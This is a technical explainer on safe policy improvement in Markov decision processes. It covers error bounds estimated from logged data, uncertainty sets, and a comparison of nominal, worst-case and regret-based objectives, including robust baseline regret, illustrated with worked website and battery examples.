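# Regret against a baseline policy as an objective for planning with an inaccurate model

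## Policies, baselines and inaccurate models

Safe policy improvement is the task of replacing a decision rule already in use with one that earns more, while guaranteeing that the replacement will not earn less. The evidence is usually data collected by running the old rule. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) defines the task as improving on a policy using only such data. Regret against a baseline is one way to specify what the replacement should achieve. It matters most when a model built from the data is accurate about some situations and badly wrong about others.

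Suppose a company uses a rule to decide which offer each visitor to its website sees. The rule has run for years, though nobody thinks it is the best possible, and the logs record what visitors saw and what they did next. An analyst could fit a simulator to those logs and use it to search for a better rule, but the new rule might do well in the simulator and badly with real visitors. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, describe hospitals and investors in the same position, and say that managers do not usually let anyone deploy an untested strategy without some assurance of how it compares with the current one.

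### The decision problem

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). A state $x$ describes the current situation, which on the website might include how far a visitor has got through the site and how satisfied they are. An action $a$ is something the company can do in that state, and the reward $r(x,a)$ is the immediate payoff. The transition probabilities $P(\cdot\mid x,a)$ give the chance of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. An initial distribution $p_0$ gives the chance of starting in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less.

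A policy $\pi$ maps states to actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a randomised policy assigns a probability to each action and draws one at every visit. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, notes that randomised policies can be awkward in practice, since a hospital would have to explain to its doctors why treatments are chosen at random. If the transition probabilities are known exactly, randomisation is unnecessary because some deterministic policy is always optimal.

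"Best" refers to the return, the expected discounted sum of rewards that policy $\pi$ earns when the transition probabilities are $\xi$:

$$\rho(\pi,\xi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(X_t,A_t)\right],$$

where $X_t$ and $A_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. The return has two arguments. The same policy has one return in the simulator and another in the real world, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from that gap.

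A three-state example, adapted from one of Grand-Clément's, illustrates this with numbers. A visitor arrives and sees an offer. The visitor either buys, with probability $q$, which earns 100, or leaves, which earns nothing. Then the next visitor arrives. With $\gamma=0.9$, the return from an arrival is $100\,\gamma q/(1-\gamma^2)$, or about $474q$, so an offer that 5 per cent of visitors accept has a return of about 23.7.

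A state's occupancy measures how much time a policy spends there. It is the discounted expected number of visits to the state, multiplied by $1-\gamma$ so that the occupancies of all states add up to 1. (Some authors, including Grand-Clément, leave out that factor.) In the example, the occupancies are 0.526 for arrival, 0.024 for purchase and 0.450 for leaving. Summing the states' rewards weighted by occupancy and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives the return of 23.7. Occupancy depends on the policy as well as on the visitors, so a new policy may send people to parts of the site where the old one seldom sent them and the logs contain the least data.

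The baseline policy, written $\pi_B$, is the fixed policy against which the company compares any replacement. (Some papers call it the reference policy.) It is normally the policy already in use and the one that produced the data, but the data can also come from a different policy. In their website experiment, Petrik and colleagues gathered samples with a policy that chose actions uniformly at random. Their baseline was the policy that would be optimal if customer satisfaction did not matter. This is a plausible baseline because it is sensible but ignores one important factor.

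### Why the best policy in the model disappoints

The nominal model, $\hat P$, is the single best estimate of the transition probabilities. If there are finitely many states, it can be computed from the logs by counting how often each next state followed action $a$ in state $x$, then dividing by the number of times $a$ was taken in $x$. Rewards also need to be estimated in many real problems, but most of this literature treats them as known and considers uncertainty only in the transitions.

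Treating $\hat P$ as the truth and computing the policy with the highest return in it goes wrong even when every estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three options that are all truly worth 0. An analyst estimates each one independently, without bias, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, and picks the option with the highest estimate. That highest estimate is 0.85 on average, and the bias comes entirely from picking the highest.

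The effect gets worse when some options have much less data than others, as is normal in the logs of a running policy. In the website example, suppose that 5 per cent of visitors accept the current offer and that the logs contain 10,000 showings of it, so its estimated acceptance rate is accurate to a fraction of a percentage point. Ten alternative offers, each with a true acceptance rate of 4 per cent, have been shown 100 times each. With so few showings, their estimated rates vary widely, and under the binomial distribution the highest of the ten averages about 7.2 per cent. More than nine times in ten, at least one alternative has a higher estimated rate than the current offer. The company would switch, expecting its return to rise from about 24 to about 34, but the return would fall to about 19.

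In an MDP, an error in one state also affects the values of others, because the value of an action depends on where it leads. If $\hat P$ overstates the chance of a purchase after one rarely used action deep in the site, then the page on which that action is available looks too valuable, and so do the pages that lead to it. The computed policy will steer visitors towards that action. The policy also selects an action in every state, so a large problem offers many more chances to choose an estimate that is too high by chance than a single choice among ten offers does.

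Researchers in several fields have encountered this problem and given it different names. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes it in auctions, where it is called the "winner's curse", and in managerial decisions, where it is called "post-decision surprise" or "the optimizer's curse".

A large dataset and an accurate model remove the random scatter in the website example, but they do not help when the model has the wrong shape. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows this with a small construction. A treatment can have any dose from 0 to 1. The true benefit rises in a straight line to a peak just short of the full dose, then collapses to zero at the full dose. An analyst with unlimited data on uniformly random doses fits a straight line through the origin. If the peak is at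 a dose of 0.99 and has a height of 100, the line fits very well, with a root-mean-square error under 6 over the data. But because the line keeps rising, the best dose according to the model is the full one, where the predicted benefit is 99.5 and the true benefit is 0. The model is accurate on average but wrong in a narrow range of doses, and the dose that maximises predicted benefit falls in that range.

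Bastani and colleagues admit that a benefit that drops so abruptly is artificial. Their more realistic test is a simulation of refugee matching, in which a government assigns refugees to cities so that more of them find work. They built the simulated world so that no assignment could beat a random one, then applied a published method that learns a model and uses it both to optimise the assignment and to evaluate it. The method estimated employment gains of around 60 per cent. This kind of evaluation is common. They sampled 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that all reported improvements from a policy optimised on data. In 53 of them, the improvement was measured with an estimated model, and in 35 of those, the same model had been used for the optimisation.

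The published gains may still be real, since a method that can report gains where none exist can also report real ones. After seeing the critique, one of the refugee-matching teams established gains using a method that does not rely on a model of outcomes. But the simulation shows that a high return in the model is poor evidence of a high return in the world, even for one-off decisions, where errors cannot accumulate over a sequence of states.

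### A set of models in place of one

The standard measure of any error in $\hat P$ in this literature is the ℓ1 distance between the estimated and true probability distributions, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Suppose the estimate for one offer is a 7.2 per cent chance of purchase and a 92.8 per cent chance of leaving, while the true chances are 4 and 96 per cent. The ℓ1 distance is $0.032+0.032=0.064$. The distance ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 2, when they have no outcome in common.

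An error function $e(x,a)$ gives, for each state and action, an upper bound on the ℓ1 distance between the nominal transition probabilities and the true ones. It can come from sample counts or from knowledge of the domain. All the models that respect the bound everywhere make up the uncertainty set:

$$\Xi=\left\{\xi:\ \lVert \xi(\cdot\mid x,a)-\hat P(\cdot\mid x,a)\rVert_1\le e(x,a)\ \text{ for every } x \text{ and } a\right\}.$$

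Half of $e(x,a)$ is the most probability that can move from some next states to others, so a bound of 2 allows any distribution over next states. If the current offer has $e=0.01$, its acceptance rate lies between 4.5 and 5.5 per cent. The promising new offer could have a rate anywhere from 3.2 to 11.2 per cent if its $e$ is 0.08, so it may be much better than the current offer or clearly worse.

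The bounds can vary widely across a problem for reasons other than the amount of data. In another example from Petrik and colleagues, a company uses a battery to buy and sell electricity. Engineers can model the battery's charging and discharging with high confidence, and nearly all of the error comes from modeling how energy prices move.

The true transition probabilities, written $P^\star$, belong to $\Xi$ as long as the bounds are correct, but nobody knows which member they are. A cautious planner therefore considers the worst member for the quantity at stake. Researchers often describe this as a game in which the company first commits to a policy, and then an opponent called "nature" picks the model from $\Xi$ that hurts the company most. Nature is just a name for taking a minimum and doesn't imply that customers or prices are hostile. The name is useful because it prompts us to ask what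 the opponent is allowed to do.

One answer to that question is rectangularity. In a rectangular uncertainty set, nature can pick the transition probabilities for each state-action pair independently of the others. The set above is rectangular, since each bound involves only one pair. Grand-Clément also treats a looser kind, in which the actions within a state may be linked and only the states are independent. The assumption is often false. Suppose the analyst is mainly unsure how sensitive visitors are to price. This one unknown affects every page of the site in the same direction, but a rectangular set also contains models in which visitors care a great deal about price on one page and not at all on the next. The worst case over such a set can be worse than anything that could actually happen. Researchers mostly accept this because rectangularity makes worst-case returns much easier to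 compute.

### What "safe" means

In this literature a policy $\pi$ is safe if its true return is at least the baseline's:

$$\rho(\pi,P^\star)\ \ge\ \rho(\pi_B,P^\star).$$

"Safe" here means only that a policy performs no worse than the baseline, which is assumed to be acceptable. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) distinguishes this from safety in the everyday sense, which means avoiding states that someone has marked as dangerous. A policy can be safe relative to the baseline and still enter those states regularly if the rewards make up for it or the baseline was no better. For example, if a hospital's current practice harms some patients, a safe replacement may go on harming them.

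Safety is also defined on average, because the return is an expectation over starting states and chance. A safe policy may leave some visitors worse off, as long as others gain at least as much, and it may perform badly in a given month.

The guarantee is also usually not certain. When the error function comes from data, the bounds hold only with some chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, so the safety guarantee holds only with that probability too. Many papers also accept a policy whose return may fall below the baseline's by a small stated margin. Galesloot and colleagues point out that a policy meeting this weaker condition may not improve on the baseline.

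Keeping the baseline is always safe but gains nothing. The company wants to change its rule where the logs support a change, and its error function indicates which comparisons the logs can support. The bounds are tight enough to tell two offers apart for some visitors, but so wide for others that either offer could be better. Maximising the return in $\hat P$ ignores this difference, so the company needs an objective that accounts for the model being good in some states and bad in others.

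## Estimating how wrong the model may be

An error function usually comes from the same logs as the nominal model. The analyst counts how many times the logs record action $a$ in state $x$, calls that count $N(x,a)$, and converts it into a bound on the ℓ1 distance between the estimated and true next-state probabilities. Petrik and colleagues use this conversion:

$$e(x,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N(x,a)}\,\log\frac{|X|\,|A|\,2^{|X|}}{\delta}}$$

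Here $|X|$ is the number of states, $|A|$ is the number of actions, and the logarithm is natural. The analyst chooses $\delta$, the acceptable probability that the bound fails somewhere. With this error function, the true model $P^\star$ lies in the uncertainty set $\Xi$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The formula starts from an inequality that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003. For one state-action pair with $N$ samples, the probability that the ℓ1 distance reaches $\epsilon$ is at most $(2^{|X|}-2)\exp(-N\epsilon^2/2)$. The exponential limits the chance of badly misjudging the probability of one particular group of next states, such as "any page in the checkout". The ℓ1 distance is twice the largest such misjudgement over all possible groups. Since $|X|$ states form $2^{|X|}$ groups, the proof adds up the chance of failure for all of them. The factor $|X||A|$ appears for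 a similar reason. The bound has to hold for every state-action pair at once, so each pair gets an equal share, $\delta/(|X||A|)$, of the permitted failure probability. Statisticians call this adding up of failure chances a union bound. (The proof also treats $N(x,a)$ as fixed in advance. In real logs the count is random, and a strict proof needs a slightly larger logarithm.)

### A worked example

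Take 36 states, 4 actions and $\delta=0.05$, which is the size of the website grid in Petrik and colleagues' experiment. The logarithm is the sum of three terms: 4.97 for the 144 state-action pairs, 24.95 for the groups of next states and 3.00 for $\delta$. The total is 32.92, so

$$e(x,a)\approx\sqrt{\frac{65.84}{N(x,a)}}.$$

The ℓ1 distance is at most 2, and the formula gives 2 or more for any count up to 16, so 16 observations of a state-action pair constrain the model no more than zero observations do. The bound falls to 0.81 with 100 samples and 0.26 with 1,000. Reaching 0.1 takes 6,584 samples of the pair, or 948,096 in total if the samples are spread evenly over the 144 pairs.

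Halving the error takes four times as much data, because $N$ is under a square root. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 per cent takes only 5 per cent more data, because $\delta$ is inside the logarithm.

Even an error of 0.1 matters because its effects accumulate over time. Suppose that in the nominal model a policy stays forever in the state with the highest reward, $R_{\max}$. In the true model, it has a 5 per cent chance at each step of falling into a state where it receives a reward of $-R_{\max}$ forever. The ℓ1 distance is 0.1, and with $\gamma=0.9$ the true return is 62 per cent below the predicted one.

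Real logs are also spread unevenly across states and actions. If the baseline is deterministic and the company has always followed it, $N(x,a)$ is zero for every other action, and $e$ is 2 for all of them. The company can estimate the baseline very accurately from such logs, but they contain no direct evidence about any alternative. It needs past variation in its decisions, deliberate experiments or outside knowledge before it can justify a change.

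The offers from the previous section are an easier case, because a visitor who sees one can only buy or leave. With two possible next states instead of 36, and eleven offers to cover, the bound becomes $\sqrt{12.17/N}$. The 10,000 showings of the current offer give $e=0.035$, so its acceptance rate could be anywhere from 3.3 to 6.7 per cent. An alternative with 100 showings and an estimated rate of 7.2 per cent could have a true rate as high as 24.6 per cent. This bound is still loose, because it does not account for rates near zero varying less from sample to sample than rates near one half. A normal approximation, also adjusted for eleven offers, puts the current offer's true rate within 0.6 percentage points of its estimate rather than 1.7.

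### Getting by with less data

Three quarters of the logarithm in the 36-state example comes from $2^{|X|}$. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) reduces this term to 4 by rewriting each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the visitor went to page 1 and, if not, whether they went to page 2. Each question has only two possible answers, so $2^{|X|}$ becomes $2^2$. The rewritten problem has more states, but the logarithm now grows logarithmically with the number of states instead of linearly. The rewriting preserves every policy's return and adds no assumptions about the world. The larger model is needed only for the proof and doesn't have to be built.

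Wienhöft and colleagues apply this to safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), a method that copies the baseline's behaviour for any state-action pair with fewer samples than a threshold. The threshold determines how much return the new policy could lose relative to the baseline. With 100 states, 4 actions, $\gamma=0.95$, returns between −1 and 1, and a permitted loss of 0.1 with 90 per cent confidence, the original SPIBB formula requires about 100 million samples per pair and the new one about 21 million. This is a saving of just under a factor of 5, although Wienhöft and colleagues describe the saving at around a hundred states as a factor of 10. A further version, which assumes beforehand that all values of each yes-or-no probability are equally likely, needs about 16 million. They call sample requirements this large infeasible in practice.

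Researchers therefore tend to choose the threshold by hand. When Wienhöft and colleagues lowered a hand-chosen threshold in line with their new formulas, SPIBB began to beat the baseline in a 25-state grid world with about half as much data. This improvement applies to SPIBB's loss formula and does not directly give a smaller $\Xi$ for the original problem. A planner who wanted a smaller $\Xi$ would have to do the worst-case calculation in the model with the extra states.

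A different approach is to raise the counts by pooling samples. In a slippery grid world, a robot may have the same chance of slipping on every square. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* pools the samples of all state-action pairs that share unknown probabilities. In its grid world, 25 states and 4 actions make 100 pairs with a single slip probability, so 5 samples of each pair give 500 samples for estimating it. The analyst has to know which pairs share a probability, but not its value.

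The paper tests this on five benchmarks with 1,024 random seeds each. Pooling cut the data needed by a factor of more than 100 in the grid world and in a rock-paper-scissors game against a biased opponent. It made no difference in a version of Pac-Man, where no pairs share a probability. The paper's other technique did help in Pac-Man. It discards any action whose best possible outcome is worse than what the player can guarantee some other way. This requires knowing which transitions are possible, but it doesn't require data on how likely they are.

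Pooling also means that an unlucky estimate affects every pair that shares it. In three of the benchmarks, the worst runs fell further below the baseline with pooling than without it. The paper points out that these falls stayed within the permitted loss, but that limit is too loose to be very reassuring. In the rock-paper-scissors game, a player gains or loses one point in each of 20 rounds, so the best and worst totals are 40 points apart. With a threshold of 200 samples, the permitted loss was 41.36. Raising the threshold to 1,000 made the falls smaller and reduced the permitted loss to 19.09, still nearly half the range.

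Knowing how part of the system works can reduce the data needed even further. In the battery example, Petrik and colleagues take the physics of charging as known and treat only the movement between ten price levels as uncertain. A planner who ignored the physics would have to estimate transitions for 1,000 state-action pairs (100 states and 10 actions), and would need about 15.8 million samples to get a bound of 0.1 from the count-based formula. Estimating only the price transitions takes about 24,500 samples. Every trading period also provides a price observation, whatever the company does with its battery. This approach assumes that the battery model is correct and that the company is too small for its trades to move the price. If either assumption is false, the error function is zero in places where the true error is not.

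Bayesian uncertainty sets use a looser kind of prior knowledge. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible transition models, and updates it with the logs. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, then draw many models from the updated distribution, measure how far each is from the average model, and pick the smallest radius that leaves out no more than a chosen fraction of them. In one of their examples, an action observed ten times led to three states 3, 2 and 5 times. At 90 per cent confidence, the count-based formula gives a radius of 1.05, while the Bayesian method gives about 0.6 with a prior that treats all distributions over the three states as equally likely.

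Whatever the true model is, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the possible datasets would give a count-based set that misses it. The Bayesian guarantee applies to the dataset the company actually has, but only if the prior is reasonable. An overconfident prior produces a small set in the wrong place, and a few samples do little to correct it.

Bayesian sets can still be larger than they need to be. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) notes that building them separately for each state-action pair again requires a union bound, which makes the sets impractical when there are many states and actions. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that they can also lead to a suboptimal policy when the goal is to maximize the return that a policy reaches with a chosen probability.

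Petrik and Russell shrink their sets further by guarding only against errors that affect the policy's return. If the analyst knows how the states rank by value, for example, the bound needs to cover only about $|X|$ groups of next states rather than $2^{|X|}$. In the 36-state example, this reduces the number of samples needed per pair for $e=0.1$ from 6,584 to about 2,310. They also propose an algorithm that fits a Bayesian set to the value functions that come up during its search for a policy.

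Neither shortcut carries over automatically to a comparison with a baseline. Both ensure that the new policy's return is no lower than predicted, and a set can do that without containing the true model. A comparison also has to allow for the baseline doing better than expected, and a set that leaves out models because they are harmless to the new policy may leave out those in which the baseline does best. The plain Bayesian set avoids this problem because it contains the true model with the stated probability.

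### Errors that no count reveals

All of these methods assume that the recorded next states are draws from $P^\star(\cdot\mid x,a)$, the same probabilities that the new policy will face. Petrik and Russell state this as their only assumption about the data. If it is false, more data makes $e$ smaller without bringing the estimate closer to $P^\star$.

It can fail if the state description leaves out something important. Suppose that returning visitors accept an offer 8 per cent of the time and new visitors 2 per cent, but the logs do not distinguish them. If half of all arrivals are returning visitors, the estimated rate settles at 5 per cent, which is correct for that mix. After a million showings, the two-outcome bound puts the true rate within 0.2 percentage points of the estimate. Now the company adopts a policy that annoys regular customers, and returning visitors fall to one in six arrivals.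 This change in the mix lowers the acceptance rate to 3 per cent, far outside the set.

An unrecorded factor that influenced both past decisions and their outcomes causes a different kind of error, which statisticians call confounding. Suppose live chat staff offer a discount only to customers who sound hesitant, and nobody records the hesitation. Hesitant customers buy 2 per cent of the time without a discount and 4 per cent with one, while the figures for everyone else are 10 and 12 per cent. The discount raises the purchase rate in both groups by 2 percentage points, but the logs show a rate of 4 per cent with the discount and 10 per cent without it, so the discount appears to reduce purchases. If half of all customers are hesitant, offering it to everyone would raise the overall purchase rate from 7 to 8 per cent. Some later methods widen the uncertainty set to allow for confounding.

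The world can also change after the company collects its data. If the true acceptance rate of an offer falls from 5 to 4 per cent, the ℓ1 distance between the old and new probabilities is 0.02. Once the logs contain more than about 30,000 showings from before the change, the bound is below 0.02, so a set centred on the old rate excludes the new one. Discarding old records reduces this risk but lowers $N$, which widens the bound.

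Wienhöft and colleagues list separate lines of research on partly observed states and on dynamics that change over time. An analyst who suspects any of these problems can also add a margin to $e(x,a)$ where they suspect it most, such as for prices in a volatile market or for decisions that staff made on instinct. The size of the margin has to come from judgement or outside evidence, because the counts contain no information about it.

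## Choosing between expected return, worst-case return and regret against the baseline

A policy can have a different return in every model in the uncertainty set $\Xi$, so the company needs a rule that turns those returns into one number before it can compare policies. It could use the return in the nominal model, the return in the worst model, the largest shortfall from the best policy for each model, or the smallest gain over the baseline. These rules can lead to different policies even when the logs and the error function are the same.

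### Return in the nominal model

The simplest rule ignores the error function:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \rho(\pi,\hat P).$$

This is an ordinary MDP, so standard algorithms solve it quickly and a deterministic policy is enough. If $\hat P$ is accurate everywhere, the solution is close to optimal. But Petrik and colleagues point out that the solution is not guaranteed to be safe. In the earlier example with ten rarely shown offers, this rule made the company switch to a worse offer.

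### Worst-case return with an accept-or-reject test

A more cautious company can judge each policy by its return in the worst model in the uncertainty set:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\ \rho(\pi,\xi).$$

A problem of this form is a robust Markov decision process (MDP). If $\Xi$ contains the true model, the true return of the policy that solves it is at least its worst-case return. With a rectangular uncertainty set, the problem is nearly as easy to solve as an ordinary MDP, and some deterministic policy is again optimal.

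The usual complaint about maximising worst-case return is that it is too cautious. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, cite earlier work showing that the resulting policies can do poorly in most scenarios that could occur. They add that rectangularity makes the problem worse.

A policy with a higher worst-case return than the baseline can still do much worse than the baseline in the true model. Suppose the baseline returns 0 in one model and 100 in another, while an alternative returns 10 in both. A planner that maximizes worst-case return would choose the alternative. If the second model is the true one, the planner's return is 90 lower than the baseline's.

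*Safe Output Feedback Improvement with Baselines* (2024) describes a similar case in control engineering. A controller's gain sets how strongly it reacts when a machine drifts off target. Some machines in the uncertainty set would run best with a lower gain than the baseline controller's, and others with a higher one. Optimising for the worst machine gives a gain close to zero, so the controller barely reacts. Comparing each candidate gain with the baseline on every machine leads to keeping the baseline gain, because no other gain is certain to be an improvement.

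A company that plans for the worst case therefore needs a separate check against the baseline. In the version that Petrik and colleagues analyse, the company first computes $\pi_0$, the policy with the highest worst-case return. It adopts $\pi_0$ only if the lowest return that $\pi_0$ has in any model in $\Xi$ is above the highest return that the baseline has in any of them. Otherwise it keeps the baseline.

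Any policy that passes is safe when $\Xi$ contains the true model, because the new policy's true return is at least its lowest return and the baseline's true return is at most its highest. But these two returns may come from different models. The company has to assume the worst case for the new policy and the best case for the baseline, even though both would face the same visitors.

### Regret against the best policy for each model

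Another way to avoid excessive caution is to ask how much better the company could have done if it had known the true model. For each model, the regret of a policy is the return of the best policy for that model minus the policy's own return. The company then minimises the largest regret over the uncertainty set:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\xi\in\Xi}\left(\max_{\pi'}\rho(\pi',\xi)-\rho(\pi,\xi)\right).$$

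In reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn policies from experience, "regret" usually means this gap to an optimal policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines it this way and says that theorists mostly study how fast it grows as an algorithm learns. Here the company fixes its policy before deployment, so the policy has a single regret for each model.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply this criterion to problems with known transitions and uncertain rewards. They trace it to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. Its main advantage is that it penalizes a policy in a given model only if another policy would have done better in that model. A recession that would ruin sales whatever the company did therefore has no influence on the choice, though it could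 determine the choice under worst-case return.

The criterion also limits the company's losses. If a policy's largest regret is $\delta$, no other policy, including the baseline, can have a return more than $\delta$ higher, whichever model in the set is true. This guarantee is weaker than safety, because $\delta$ is usually positive and may be large when the model is poor.

Regret is harder to optimise than worst-case return. Rigter and colleagues note that the best policy may have to randomise to hedge between models, and *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the problem is computationally hard for general uncertainty sets with flat faces.

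### Regret against the baseline

Petrik and colleagues keep the comparison within each model but replace the best policy for that model with the baseline:

$$\pi_S\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\ \bigl(\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\bigr).$$

The guaranteed improvement is the largest worst-case difference in return that a policy can achieve over the baseline. This differs from the regret in a 2009 paper by Xu and Mannor, which measures the gap to the optimal policy. Neither measure is a special case of the other. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that the reference policy here is fixed, whereas the optimal policy changes from one model to the next. Optimising the worst-case difference from a fixed reference is called relative pessimism, and optimising the worst-case return itself is called absolute pessimism. The same survey adds that the difference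 can be numerically more stable to optimise than the return itself.

The signs can be confusing. Petrik and colleagues say that their method minimises "the (negative) regret" with respect to the baseline. Baseline regret is $\rho(\pi_B,\xi)-\rho(\pi,\xi)$, the baseline's return minus the new policy's, so a negative value is an improvement. Minimising the worst-case regret is the same as maximising the guaranteed improvement:

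$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\xi\in\Xi}\bigl(\rho(\pi_B,\xi)-\rho(\pi,\xi)\bigr)=-\max_{\pi}\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\bigl(\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\bigr).$$

If a policy gains at least 3 over the baseline in every model, and exactly 3 in the worst one, its worst-case baseline regret is −3. The word "negative" describes the regret values that the company hopes to reach. Misreading it as an instruction to multiply the regret by −1 and then minimise would lead to the policy with the most regret. A reviewer of the paper by Petrik and colleagues correctly described the method as maximising the negative of the worst-case regret, which is equivalent to minimising that regret.

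Papers that work with costs reverse the subtraction. In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), $V(\pi)$ is a quantity to minimise, so regret is $V(\pi)-V(\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the baseline. A negative value is still an improvement. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses the name "baseline-relative max-min improvement" for the version that the company maximises.

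The proof that $\pi_S$ is safe takes two lines:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\bigl(\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\bigr)\ \ge\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\bigl(\rho(\pi_B,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\bigr)=0,$$

$$\rho(\pi_S,P^\star)-\rho(\pi_B,P^\star)\ \ge\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\bigl(\rho(\pi_S,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\bigr)\ \ge\ 0.$$

The first line holds because the baseline is one of the candidates and its improvement over itself is 0 in every model. The second holds because the true model $P^\star$ is in $\Xi$, so the true difference is at least the smallest difference over $\Xi$.

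The proof doesn't depend on rectangularity or the ℓ1 distance, but it does require the baseline to be among the policies that the company searches. If the company considers only simple rules and its current policy is complicated, every candidate might be worse than the baseline in some model, and the maximum could be negative.

Any policy whose worst-case difference is at least 0 is safe, so the company doesn't need to find the exact maximum. But even checking whether a single policy meets this condition can be computationally hard.

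### A certain gain that the accept-or-reject test turns down

Petrik and colleagues use a problem with two states to show how much the choice of models matters. In the first state, the company knows exactly what each action does. The baseline earns 0 there, and a new policy earns 1 by taking a different action. Both policies then move to the second state, where they take the same action. That action is worth either 10 or −10 after discounting, and the company does not know which.

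The new policy therefore returns 11 or −9, and the baseline returns 10 or −10. Switching gains 1 in either case. The new policy also has the higher worst-case return, so the company would compute it as its candidate $\pi_0$. But the accept-or-reject test compares the candidate's worst return, −9, with the baseline's best return, 10, so the company rejects the candidate.

The baseline would fail the same test against itself, because −10 is less than 10. Even a larger gain might not be enough. If the new policy earned 19 in the first state instead of 1, it would return 29 or 9, and the company would still reject it because 9 is less than 10. With baseline regret, the company compares 11 with 10 and −9 with −10, so the guaranteed improvement is 1 and it switches. The unknown outcome affects both returns equally, so it cancels out of the difference.

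The new policy can pass the test with more data, but it may need a lot. Suppose the second state leads to the good outcome with an unknown probability, which the company estimates from its logs. An ℓ1 error of $e$ lets this probability vary by $e/2$ in either direction, so the baseline's return can vary over a range of $20e$ (unless the estimate is close to 0 or 1). The gain of 1 has to exceed this range, so $e$ must be below 0.05. For a single action with two outcomes and 95 per cent confidence, the count-based bound is about $\sqrt{7.38/N}$, which falls below 0.05 after about 2,950 observations. If the company used baseline regret, it could make the same change with no observations of the second state.

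### When the two kinds of regret disagree

In the two-state problem, the new policy is best in both models, so regret against the optimum leads to the same choice as baseline regret. The two objectives can also favor different policies, for example when the baseline returns 5 in both of two possible models and an alternative returns 4 in the first and 20 in the second.

The company misses out on 15 if it keeps the baseline and the second model is true, but loses only 1 if it switches and the first is true, so regret against the optimum favours the alternative. Baseline regret favours the baseline because the alternative does worse in the first model, however large its gain in the second.

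| | Two-state problem: baseline | Two-state problem: new policy | Second problem: baseline | Second problem: alternative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Return in first model | 10 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Return in second model | −10 | −9 | 5 | 20 |
| Worst-case return (higher is better) | −10 | −9 | 5 | 4 |
| Worst-case regret against the optimum (lower is better) | 1 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Worst-case baseline regret (lower is better) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

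Randomising does not remove the disagreement. If the company picks the alternative with probability $\lambda$ at the start and then sticks with its choice, its regret against the optimum is $\lambda$ in the first model and $15(1-\lambda)$ in the second. The larger of the two is smallest when $\lambda=15/16$, or about 0.94. The company's baseline regret in the first model is also $\lambda$, which is 0 only if it never chooses the alternative.

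Keeping the baseline here looks too cautious to anyone willing to assign probabilities to the models. The alternative has the higher expected return if the second model has more than a 1 in 16 chance of being true. The company might still keep the baseline because it has no basis for such a probability, or because it has promised that returns will not fall. A hospital that needs a regulator's approval for any change could be in that position. Keeping the baseline gives up a possible gain of 15 to avoid a possible loss of 1, and baseline regret has no parameter that would make this trade less uneven.

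The choice also depends on which policy the company already uses. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* notes that different reference policies lead to different behaviour. If the company were already using the alternative, switching to the steady policy would gain 1 in the first model and lose 15 in the second, so it would keep the alternative. Under regret against the baseline, two companies with the same options and evidence could therefore both be right to keep different policies, whereas regret against the optimum gives both the same answer.

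### How far the new policy may be from the best one

A safe policy may still be much worse than the best one available. Petrik and colleagues measure this with the performance loss,

$$\Phi(\pi)=\rho(\pi^\star,P^\star)-\rho(\pi,P^\star),$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the best policy in the true model. This is the policy's regret against the optimum in the true model, so the earlier limit $\delta$ is also a limit on performance loss.

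For the policy $\pi_{\text{sim}}$ that maximises the return in the nominal model, they prove that

$$\Phi(\pi_{\text{sim}})\ \le\ \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{x,a}e(x,a),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward. For the policy that minimises baseline regret, they prove that

$$\Phi(\pi_S)\ \le\ \min\left\{\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\bigl(\bar e(\pi^\star)+\bar e(\pi_B)\bigr),\ \Phi(\pi_B)\right\}.$$

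Here $\bar e(\pi)$ is the average of the error function over state-action pairs, weighted by $\pi$'s occupancies in the true model. The factor $(1-\gamma)^2$ appears because a wrong transition can affect all later rewards, and the policy can encounter another at every step.

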